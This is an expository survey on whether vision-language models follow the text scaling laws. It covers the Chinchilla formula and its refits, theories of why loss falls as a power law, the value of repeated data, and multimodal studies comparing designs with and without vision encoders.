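# Do multimodal models scale like text models, and what forecasts of their abilities depend on the answer

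## The text scaling law and three ways a multimodal law could resemble it

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used in training. For text-only models, these formulas hold over many orders of magnitude. Developers use them to decide how large a model to build, and how much text to train it on, before they pay for the full run.

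Many current models are vision-language models, which accept images and text and produce at least text, so they can describe a photograph or answer a question about a chart. Researchers disagree about whether these models follow the text scaling law, a modified version of it, or a law in which the amount of data matters less than what the data contain. Forecasts of visual ability based on planned budgets depend on which of these is true.

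### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its numerical weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss measures prediction error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the data. A loss of 2 in natural logarithms means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 14%.

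Researchers count compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. For each training token, the model makes its prediction with one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore roughly 6ND.

### The Chinchilla formula

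The usual reference point for text dates from 2022, when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described over 400 text models that they had trained at DeepMind. The models ran from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. To the final losses the team fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains because a sentence can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size, since even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of D tokens. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they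 shrink as N and D grow. All the runs used to fit the formula made less than one full pass over the data, so it describes training on fresh tokens, not repeated ones.

The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.285. (The paper prints β as 0.28; the more precise figure survives in comments in its source files, and the difference turns out to matter.)

Because C = 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens when compute is fixed. The compute-optimal split is the combination of N and D with the lowest loss for that budget. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which means that a 1% increase in size and a 1% increase in tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. The best size then grows as C^a, with a = β/(α+β), and the best number of tokens as C^b, with b = α/(α+β). Hoffmann and colleagues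 got a = 0.46 and b = 0.54 this way, so with ten times the compute, the best model is about 2.9 times as large and is trained on about 3.5 times as many tokens. Their two other estimation methods gave nearly equal exponents, 0.50 and 0.50 with one and 0.49 and 0.51 with the other.

The team then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

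Under these constants, ten times as many tokens would shrink the data term to about 52% of its value (a factor of 10^−0.285) and leave E unchanged. At Chinchilla's own size and data, E is 1.69, the model-size term is 0.085 and the data term is 0.142, for a predicted loss of 1.92. Scaling can reduce only the last two terms, which make up a small part of the loss. Tenfold data would cut the data term to 0.074 and the loss to 1.85, and a further tenfold increase would lower the loss by less than 0.04.

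### What later refits changed

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 of the original data points off a published figure and refitted the same formula. Their constants differ from the original ones, mainly because the original fitting procedure stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
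|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Exponent for the best size | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Exponent for the best number of tokens | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Best tokens per parameter, near Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |
| Data term left after ten times the data | 52% | 43% |

Under the 2022 constants, Chinchilla itself, with 20 tokens per parameter, had far too little data. Under the refitted constants it had about the right amount, which agrees with the two other estimation methods. The higher β does not make extra data more valuable, however, because the gain also depends on the size of the data term, and the refit moves part of that term into E. At Chinchilla's scale the data term is now only 0.075, and ten times as much data would reduce the loss by 0.043, compared with 0.068 under the 2022 constants.

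The widely used ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A developer who expects many users has a reason to train a smaller model for longer, since it costs less to run.

Other researchers question how scaling laws are fitted. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed published scaling laws and found that studies differ in their equation, training set-up and optimisation method, and that each of these can affect the conclusions. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) deals with biases in one of the 2022 methods, which fits a parabola to the losses of differently sized models at a single compute budget.

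Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) also revised the shape of the formula in *Skaling*. The Chinchilla formula adds its two penalties, so the benefit of more data is the same for a small model as for a large one. They found that growing size and data together lowers the loss more than separate terms allow. They therefore raise the sum of the penalties to a power k, which gives L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, where k = 1 returns the Chinchilla formula. On their own set of runs, the average error for the largest held-out models fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. On a second set, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. The Chinchilla formula was already accurate to within 1% in the middle of the tested range, so it remains a fair description for most purposes.

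The uncertainty gets large when the law is extrapolated far. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of text runs, including Chinchilla's, and searched for every choice of constants that fits at least as well as the one the standard procedure finds. At 300 times the largest compute in each set, equally good fits gave forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread comes from poor optimisation and would shrink with a better search, but some would remain. On artificial data, the forecasts from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

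The text law holds reliably within the range of the experiments, but its exponents are uncertain by several hundredths. Any comparison with multimodal models has to allow for that uncertainty.

### How an image enters a language model

A model that works on tokens has to divide images into pieces. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) resize each image to 224 by 224 pixels and divide it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. A linear map turns each patch's pixel values into a list of numbers as long as the one that represents a text token, so that patches and text tokens can go in the same sequence. Some other models go further and replace parts of the image with codes from a fixed list. In both cases, "token" can mean a piece of text or a piece of an image, which are rather different things, and D in a multimodal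 scaling law is the total of both.

In early fusion, the patches go straight into the main model, which handles both image and text from its first layer on. In late fusion, a separate network called the vision encoder processes the image first and passes its output to the language model. Because the encoder has its own parameters and workload, the compute formula becomes six times the sum of two products, the encoder's parameters times the image tokens and the language model's parameters times all the tokens.

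Most vision-language models have a late-fusion design, in which developers join a separately pretrained vision encoder and language model with a connecting module. The language model is then called the language backbone. The model in *Caption First, VQA Second* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has a typical division of size, with 0.4 billion parameters in the vision encoder and 2.5 billion in the language backbone.

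D is ambiguous when a multimodal model is built on a backbone already trained on text. D can include only the tokens of the multimodal stage, or also the backbone's earlier text tokens, which are often far more numerous. Native multimodal models are trained from scratch on images and text together, so they avoid this ambiguity and allow the cleanest comparison with the text law.

The text that accompanies the images comes in several formats, two of which matter most here. Caption data pair an image with a description, and visual question answering (VQA) data pair it with questions and their answers. Zou and colleagues show one photograph in both formats. The caption is "A Shiba Inu dog running along the grassland." The VQA version asks which animal is running on the grassland, and the answer is "Dog". Anyone could write this question and answer from the caption alone, and they leave out the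 breed. A different question, say about the colour of the dog's collar, would add something the caption lacks, but one photograph can't show how often real VQA data do this.

### Three meanings of "analogous"

Saying that multimodal models scale like text models can mean that the two have the same shape of curve, the same exponents or the same underlying driver. Each claim needs its own evidence.

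A multimodal law has the same shape as the text law if the loss on multimodal data follows E + A/N^α + B/D^β, whatever the values of the constants. A developer can then train a few small models, fit the curve and extrapolate, at least as long as the mixture of data stays the same.

A stronger claim is that the exponents are also the same, meaning that α and β are close to their text values, so experience with text carries over to splitting a multimodal budget. An exact match is too much to expect, because estimates vary even for text. Two fits to largely the same runs gave β values of 0.285 and 0.366. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated one of their analyses on other data, the exponent for the best model size was 0.50 on web text and 0.53 on computer code. The constant E does not belong in this comparison, because some data are harder to predict than others.

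The two laws have the same driver if the loss falls for the same reason in both. For text, the usual candidate is the number of tokens, because more text is assumed to keep adding new facts and patterns. For images and text together, the driver might be something only loosely related to the number of tokens.

A vision-language model's loss can follow a power law in tokens, as a text model's does, even when something other than the token count determines it. Suppose that the model's data penalty depends only on the number K of distinct facts in its training data, as G/K^γ. Suppose also that K grows as D^s, where D is the number of training tokens, when a team gathers more data of the same kind, with s below 1 because later images partly repeat earlier ones. The penalty then falls as D^(−γs), which is a power law in tokens. With γ = 0.57 and s = 0.5, the exponent is 0.285, the same as Chinchilla's.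 A team that recorded only tokens and loss would not notice the difference until it changed how it built its data. If it turned its existing captions into extra questions, D would rise but K would not, and the loss would stay above the forecast. If it packed more facts into the same number of tokens, the loss would drop with no change in D.

Even in text models, a smooth curve can have several causes. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes one part of the loss to interference between features, which arises because a model must represent many more features than it has dimensions. It attributes another part to how successive layers average out each other's errors.

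Much of the apparent conflict in the multimodal literature comes from mixing these meanings. Shukor and colleagues fitted the text formula to native multimodal models and got exponents in the range of the text values, which is evidence about shape and exponents. Zou and colleagues use benchmark scores instead of loss curves to argue that multimodal scaling follows "a related but distinct principle". Their claim is mainly about the driver, so both papers could be right.

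Zou and colleagues propose knowledge density as the driver, meaning the number of distinct objects, attributes, relations, events and facts in a training sample. They contrast it with supervision variety (which they call task diversity), the number of kinds of task or question format in the training data. Adding the question about the animal to the dog's caption increases supervision variety without changing knowledge density. Extending the caption to include where the breed comes from increases only knowledge density.

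## Why more tokens help a text model

The idea that a text model's token count stands in for its knowledge is based on how unevenly facts and skills occur in text. Some, such as the capital of France or the use of a comma, appear constantly, but most are rare. A small sample already contains the common ones many times. A larger sample adds rarer ones, each of which improves fewer predictions than the one before, so the loss keeps falling, but more and more slowly.

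### From rare items to a power law

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives the simplest mathematical version. A learner memorises n examples, each consisting of an item and its label. It labels an item correctly if it has seen that item before and otherwise makes an error. If item i makes up a share θᵢ of the data, the chance that it appears in none of the n examples is (1 − θᵢ)^n. The expected error is therefore the sum of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^n over all items.

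With m equally common items, the error after n examples is (1 − 1/m)^n, or roughly e^(−n/m), so it falls exponentially. Real data are rarely so even. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the item at rank i has a share proportional to 1/i^(1+α), for some α above zero. After n examples, the learner has probably seen every item with a share above about 1/n. Ignoring constants, these are the items up to rank k = n^(1/(1+α)). The remaining items make up a share of the data proportional to 1/k^α, so the error is proportional to n^(−α/(1+α)), which is a power law.

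With α = 0.4, the exponent is 0.286, almost exactly the data exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. The formula then gives these error rates:

| Examples seen | 1,000 equally common items | Unlimited items, Zipf with α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 27% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 14% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 7% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | 4% |

In the Zipf case, the learner has learned the items down to about rank 60 after 1,000 examples and about rank 320 after 10,000. The error only halves, because the newly learned items are rare. It keeps falling with more examples because there are always rarer items left to learn.

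Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied the same idea to neural networks. They suppose that a network learns indivisible facts and skills, which they call quanta, starting with those that are useful most often. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the penalty for limited model size falls as N^(−α). If every quantum takes a fixed number of examples to learn, the penalty for limited data falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), as in Hutter's model. They trained small networks on an artificial problem made of 500 subtasks with Zipf frequencies and confirmed that this can happen. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, and the average over many such jumps was a smooth power law.

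Their evidence from real language models is much weaker. They took 10,000 next-token predictions by the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models, and grouped those that called for similar parameter changes, which they treated as a rough sign that the predictions relied on the same skill. They ranked the groups by size and found that size fell as a power of rank with an exponent of 1.24, whereas the theory and Pythia's measured scaling implied 1.08. The team put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the test can't distinguish 1.08 from 1.34, the value that follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' model-size exponent.

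The theory also implies that a model-size exponent of 0.34 or 0.35 should come with a data exponent of about 0.25, but the two fits to the Chinchilla runs gave data exponents of 0.285 and 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar mismatch, in which the quantization model predicts the model-size exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

There is good, direct evidence that a text model's recall of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and over 55% when there were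 about 10,000. The rare questions don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people did best on the questions with the fewest documents. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Without them, the model lost much of its accuracy on the questions that had previously had many documents. These results concern factual recall, while a model's prediction loss also depends on grammar, style and reasoning.

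### Rival explanations

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) argue in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that if the data vary in d independent directions, a model has to approximate a d-dimensional surface, and the number of parameters needed for a finer approximation rises steeply with d. They predict a model-size exponent of about 4/d, so the text value of 0.34 would correspond to about 12 dimensions.

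Another explanation is that more data let a model use more context, because faint correlations between distant tokens only stand out from noise in a large sample. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer. From these two statistics alone, they predicted data exponents of 0.185 for a collection of simple stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles, which agreed with the curves they measured. However, the models in these tests used only a few tens of tokens of context, and both exponents are far below Chinchilla's.

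Other researchers look for the cause inside the model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) traces the fall in loss with model size to the interference between features that Liu's trilogy describes, and finds it across a wide range of data structures. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, make a similar case for data. A language model converts its scores into probabilities using the softmax function, and as the probability of the correct token approaches 1, the corrections from training shrink. They argue that the loss therefore falls as a power of training time, with an exponent of one third, almost regardless of the data. On this view, the content of the data changes the coefficients A and B but not the exponents. One third lies between the two Chinchilla estimates, and when Liu and Gore fitted the exponent freely to four Pythia models, they got values from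 0.31 to 0.37.

A power law in the loss is not enough to decide between these accounts. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small models to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points with randomly placed links. These data contain no Zipf distribution or other power law, yet the loss still fell as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75.

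A better test is to change the data and see whether the exponents change. When Barkeshli and colleagues replaced real text with progressively simpler artificial text, the model-size exponent changed steadily, which counts against fixed exponents. The data exponent stayed near 0.5, which doesn't fit the view that the richness of the text determines it. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of the data may matter most early in training and softmax later. That could reconcile the findings, but the experiments that found exponents depending on the data were far smaller than current training runs.

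The long tail is thus well supported as an explanation of how models acquire facts, but it has not been shown to explain the loss exponent. This matters for comparisons with vision-language models because, if the architecture fixes the exponents, a multimodal model would have the same ones as a text model whatever its images contained. In that case, we could not learn what determines the exponents by finding that they match.

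### How much knowledge fits in a model

The knowledge account also requires the model to have enough capacity to store the knowledge in the data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity by training models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times, often in different wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

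Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They used random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so their figure covers everything a model memorises, not only facts it can be asked about. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also finds that capacity grows in proportion to model size, and that rare facts are hard to memorise.

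Two training sets with the same number of tokens can also leave a model with very different amounts of knowledge, depending on how much of the text is junk. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven junk tokens with every useful one, the models' capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20 if each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 if it appeared 1,000 times. Adding a marker to the useful text, like a website's name at the top of a page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

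Better training methods do not seem to have raised the number of facts a model stores per parameter. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open models, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models had no detectable advantage over older ones of the same size on these questions, even though small models have caught up with much larger predecessors on reasoning benchmarks. Li concludes that skills, unlike arbitrary facts, can be compressed into fewer parameters.

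### What repeated text is worth

Repeating text raises the token count without adding any facts, so it separates the two directly. The usual reference is a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that, for a fixed compute budget, up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text. They expressed this as effective data, the amount of fresh data that would help as much:

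effective data = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R\* is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Effective data cannot exceed U(1 + R\*), however many passes a developer makes.

In this formula, repeated tokens can stop helping but can't raise the loss. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that many passes can raise it, especially in large models, which overfit sooner. They keep the Chinchilla formula, count repeated tokens as fresh, and add a penalty that in its simplest form is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, the best choice under the older formula was 950 million parameters and 7 passes, while under a fuller version of theirs it was 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes.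 For the same compute, the larger model reached a lower loss, 2.88 compared with 2.96.

The size of the penalty depends on the training method. Strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, cut the penalty by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) lowered the loss further by also training models to predict text from inputs with randomly hidden tokens.

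*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) directly compared runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes for models trained on 300. With a fixed stock of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Four passes is therefore a reasonable average, but the number varies with model size and tokens per parameter.

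The simplest knowledge theory can't explain why a second pass over the data helps so much. Hutter's learner memorises everything at first sight, so it would gain nothing from a repeat. Real models need many exposures to store a fact, so a second pass can strengthen what they only partly learned the first time. Liu and Gore go further and argue that, once the data are varied enough, the number of training steps limits a model more than the amount of unique text does. Either way, extra tokens help partly by giving the model more practice.

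### More kinds of task

The clearest tests of varied supervision come from instruction tuning, in which developers take a language model trained on ordinary text and train it further on tasks phrased as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei and colleagues found that performance on unfamiliar kinds of task improved as they added more kinds to the training set. Wang and colleagues (2022) extended this work with *Super-NaturalInstructions*, a collection of over 1,600 tasks. Each doubling of the number of tasks improved performance by roughly the same amount, while extra examples of the same task soon stopped helping.

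The gains from adding tasks shrank as the collections grew. Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, finetuned models on up to 1,836 tasks and got most of the improvement from the first 282. They suggested that the later tasks may not have been different enough to teach anything new, or that instruction tuning mainly teaches a model to express knowledge it already has.

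A more recent result fits the second suggestion. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, when models train on long worked solutions, repeating a smaller set works better than adding new examples. If this stage were a major source of new knowledge, adding new examples should have worked better. The study varied the number of examples but not the number of task types, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of supervision variety.

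### When the token count is a good guide

The number of tokens predicts progress only while every tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the number of distinct items by the same factor, which is about 5 in the Zipf example above. For words, this pattern is called Heaps' law, under which the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) uses Heaps' law to derive a power law for the loss from Zipf's law. The proof depends on how much each additional stretch of text contributes, so a large total vocabulary is not enough.

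Web text probably meets the condition because large collections of it are much alike. Kandpal and colleagues ranked quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five text collections, and the rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 with one another. Adding more web text therefore extends the same long tail of rare topics. Heavy repetition or a growing share of junk would break this pattern and make the token count overstate progress.

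For images, the question is whether ten times as many patches and captions also multiply the number of distinct objects, relations and facts by a constant factor, and whether that factor is close to the one for text.

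## Loss curves of models that read images and write text

The large scaling studies measure how the loss falls as models, data and compute grow, but they do not count the distinct objects and facts in their images. This work began with *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan et al., 2020), which extended power-law fits from text to images, video and pairs of images and text.

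Most later studies use models that take images as input but predict only text. In these models, an image affects the loss only by making the words near it easier to predict. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that for models that also predict images, the optimal amount of image data grows faster than the optimal amount of text.

### One formula for text, captions and web pages

In an April 2025 study, Shukor and colleagues trained 457 native multimodal models with 0.3 to 4 billion active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts, or sparse model, sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks.

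The standard training mixture was 45% image captions, 45% interleaved documents (web pages with pictures between passages of text) and 10% plain text. Slightly more than half of the tokens were image patches. The team measured the loss on held-out examples of each kind and fitted the Chinchilla formula to each loss and to their average. These are the results for dense models with early fusion:

| Held-out data | E | α (model size) | β (data) | Exponent for the best size | Exponent of loss in compute | Loss reduction from ten times the compute |
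|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.22 | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.525 | −0.042 | 9% |
| Interleaved documents | 1.97 | 0.297 | 0.338 | 0.532 | −0.046 | 10% |
| Captions | 1.57 | 0.311 | 0.339 | 0.520 | −0.061 | 13% |
| Average | 1.90 | 0.301 | 0.335 | 0.526 | −0.049 | 11% |

(In one place the paper's running text gives captions the same −0.046 as interleaved documents, which is a misprint.)

The last two columns come from a simpler fit, in which the whole loss is proportional to a power of compute, with no floor E. The average exponent in this fit is −0.049, almost the same as the −0.048 for GPT-3, OpenAI's text model from 2020.

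The total loss on captions falls fastest in this fit because a larger share of it is reducible, which doesn't imply that models learn from images faster than from text. When a developer splits compute optimally, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β). This gives a γ of 0.161 for text, 0.158 for interleaved documents and 0.162 for captions, so ten times the compute removes about 31% of the reducible loss in all three cases. For text-only models, the figure is 30% with the constants of Hoffmann and colleagues and 34% with those of Besiroglu and colleagues.

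These exponents are less certain than three decimal places suggest. When Shukor and colleagues refitted the formula to 100 random resamples of their runs, the standard deviation was 0.03 for the data exponent β and 0.10 for α, which was less certain mainly because they had trained few different model sizes. The fitted curve still predicted the losses of models with 8 billion parameters, which the team had left out of the fit, with an average error of only 0.55%.

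The team also tried three other mixtures, with 76 models for each. The exponent for the best model size was 0.53 and 0.52 in the two mixtures with at least 40% captions, and 0.57 and 0.58 in those with 30% and 20%. They take this as a sign that longer training helps more than a larger model when there are many image tokens. The differences are smaller than the exponent's standard deviation (0.09), so the pattern is weak evidence by itself.

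### Separate curves for text and multimodal data

An average over three kinds of data can hide differences between them. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore fitted the text loss and the multimodal loss separately. The multimodal loss covers only the words in captions and interleaved documents. Their sparse models had no vision encoder and came in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They trained every model on 250 billion tokens of plain text, and some also on 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens, which include the image patches.

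For the text loss, the exponent for the best model size stayed near 0.65 across mixtures. For the multimodal loss, it fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as the ratio of multimodal to text tokens rose from 0.1 to 0.3. As in Shukor and colleagues' mixtures, more multimodal data shifted the best split of compute away from model size and towards more training tokens.

The same runs show how much training on images reduces text performance. Wu and colleagues assumed that all mixtures share the same loss floor and the same exponent in compute, so changing the mixture can only shift the text loss curve along the compute axis. They then calculated how much total compute each mixture needs to match the text loss of a model trained only on text.

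| Ratio of multimodal to text tokens | Text compute needed | Total compute needed | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 1.047 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.915 | 1.098 | 9.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.899 | 1.169 | 16.9% |

Multimodal tokens evidently replace some of the text, since the extra compute would otherwise be 10%, 20% and 30%. Each unit of compute used on multimodal data saved about half a unit of text compute at the lowest ratio and 0.37 units at the highest. These figures assume a common floor and exponent, and a developer might have to change the model size to achieve them.

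Three of the same researchers then tested whether the pictures or the accompanying words were responsible. In *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on the same data in the same order, at a ratio of 0.3. One model in each pair received the images, while the other got padding of the same length in their place.

At equal size and compute, the text losses of the two versions differed by at most 0.13%. The exponent for the best model size was 0.649 with images and 0.645 with padding. The multimodal tokens must therefore have saved text compute almost entirely through their words.

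On the multimodal data, images lowered the loss, and the reduction grew with compute. Along the curve of lowest loss, the padded models' loss was 3.4% higher at about 10^19 FLOPs of multimodal compute and 8.1% higher at 2.5 × 10^20. The gap grew roughly as compute to the power 0.26, so ten times the compute multiplied it by about 1.8.

Even at the top of that range, the images reduced the loss by only about 7.5%. The remaining loss comes from the difficulty of predicting words from other words, which a text model also faces. A multimodal loss curve therefore partly measures text prediction, so its resemblance to a text model's curve is weaker evidence about learning from images than it seems. Because the contribution of images grows with compute, the resemblance might also fade in larger runs.

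### Whether a model needs a vision encoder

Shukor and colleagues also compared early and late fusion, training every part from scratch. The loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate in both designs, with exponents of −0.0492 for early fusion and −0.0494 for late fusion. Early fusion did slightly better in small models, but the gap closed as models grew. The best late-fusion models were larger and used fewer tokens. (The paper's table gives their size exponent as 0.636, but its α and β imply about 0.54.) Early-fusion models also trained faster and used less memory, and the team concluded that a vision encoder has no inherent advantage.

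Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. They trained dense models with language backbones of 0.6 to 6.4 billion parameters, all from scratch and on the same data, and compared designs at equal total compute. With backbones of at least 1.7 billion parameters, a model without a vision encoder needed 2.4 to 3.8 times as much compute to match the caption loss of a model with one. The two designs had equal text loss.

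They found two likely reasons for the disagreement. Shukor and colleagues had updated the encoder at a small fraction of the learning rate of the rest of the model. They had tried a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth, but never the full rate. Brown and colleagues repeated this with a backbone of 1 billion parameters:

| Design | Encoder's learning rate | Caption loss |
|---|---|---|
| With encoder | full | 1.096 |
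| With encoder | one tenth | 1.211 |
| With encoder | one hundredth | 1.230 |
| Without encoder | – | 1.243 |

Nearly all of the encoder's advantage disappeared at the lower rates. When the team also replaced the captions written by another model with the original descriptions from the web, the model without an encoder outperformed the one with an encoder, as in the 2025 study.

The other reason is that the loss was averaged. Plain text involves no images, and the loss on interleaved documents hardly differed between the designs, so the average understates any difference in vision. In one comparison, two models had the same averaged loss, although the one with an encoder scored 4.8 points higher on visual question answering. This explanation is convincing because Brown and colleagues reproduced the earlier result when they adopted its settings.

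A model benefits from parameters that only images use, provided they come early, whether they sit in a separate encoder or inside the main model. A larger total number of parameters does not explain the encoder's advantage. An encoder-free model with a backbone of 1.7 billion parameters averaged 39.0% on 16 visual question answering benchmarks, compared with 44.4% for one with an encoder of 0.4 billion parameters. Adding 0.4 billion parameters to the shared backbone left the score at about 39%. Reserving the same number of parameters for image tokens raised the score to 45.0% when they were in the first eight layers, but the score was 35.1% when they were in the last eight.

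The two earlier lines of work fit this finding better than their conclusions suggest. In Shukor and colleagues' sparse models, some experts specialised in images or in text without being assigned to either, most clearly in the early and last layers. *NaViL* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave image tokens their own experts and reached the same loss with a tenth of the data.

Tian and colleagues also asked how large an encoder should be. They combined language models of 0.5, 1.8 and 7 billion parameters with encoders of 75 million to 2.4 billion. With the encoder fixed at 600 million parameters, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the language model's size. Enlarging the encoder had diminishing returns, and beyond some point it hardly reduced the loss. That point came at a larger encoder size for larger language models, and the best encoder size grew roughly as a power of the language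 model's size. The exponent is very uncertain because the study used only three language models, all of them already trained on text. The result is still evidence against the common practice of using the same encoder for language models of every size.

It may also help to explain a forecast that encoders will lose their advantage. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse models with and without a pretrained encoder. At the largest budget, the models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times the compute to reach the same multimodal loss, but their loss was falling faster. The extrapolated curves cross at about 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, or twice that if developers train on five times the optimal number of tokens.

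Their encoder stayed the same size while the language model grew, so the predicted catch-up could be partly due to the encoder becoming too small. Brown and colleagues enlarged the encoder together with the backbone and saw no sign of the curves crossing up to 3 × 10^22 FLOPs. In a separate series with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and a fixed-size encoder, the encoder's lead on visual question answering shrank from 6.8 points at 2.9 × 10^21 FLOPs to 2.8 points at ten times that budget.

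The crossing point also depends on the kind of data. In Chen and colleagues' fits, it comes first for science and mathematics problems, where much of the image is text and symbols, and much later for captions and for reading text in pictures. All the images in Brown and colleagues' main training came with captions, so both studies would predict a lasting gap there.

### Why the best splits disagree

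The studies differ most on how to divide compute between model size and tokens. If the optimal model size grows as compute raised to an exponent near 0.5, model size and tokens should grow in the same proportion. A higher exponent means that model size should grow faster than tokens.

| Study | Type of model | Exponent for the best size, text loss | Exponent for the best size, multimodal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
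| Shukor and colleagues | dense, no encoder | 0.525 | 0.520 (captions), 0.532 (interleaved) |
| Wu and colleagues | sparse, no encoder | about 0.65 | 0.686 to 0.622 |
| Chen and colleagues | sparse, no encoder | 0.427 | 0.570 |
| Chen and colleagues | sparse, with encoder | 0.422 | 0.464 |

The difference is large over a long extrapolation. If compute grows a thousandfold, the model should be 38 times as large and train on 26 times as many tokens with an exponent of 0.526. With an exponent of 0.65, it should be 89 times as large and train on only 11 times as many tokens.

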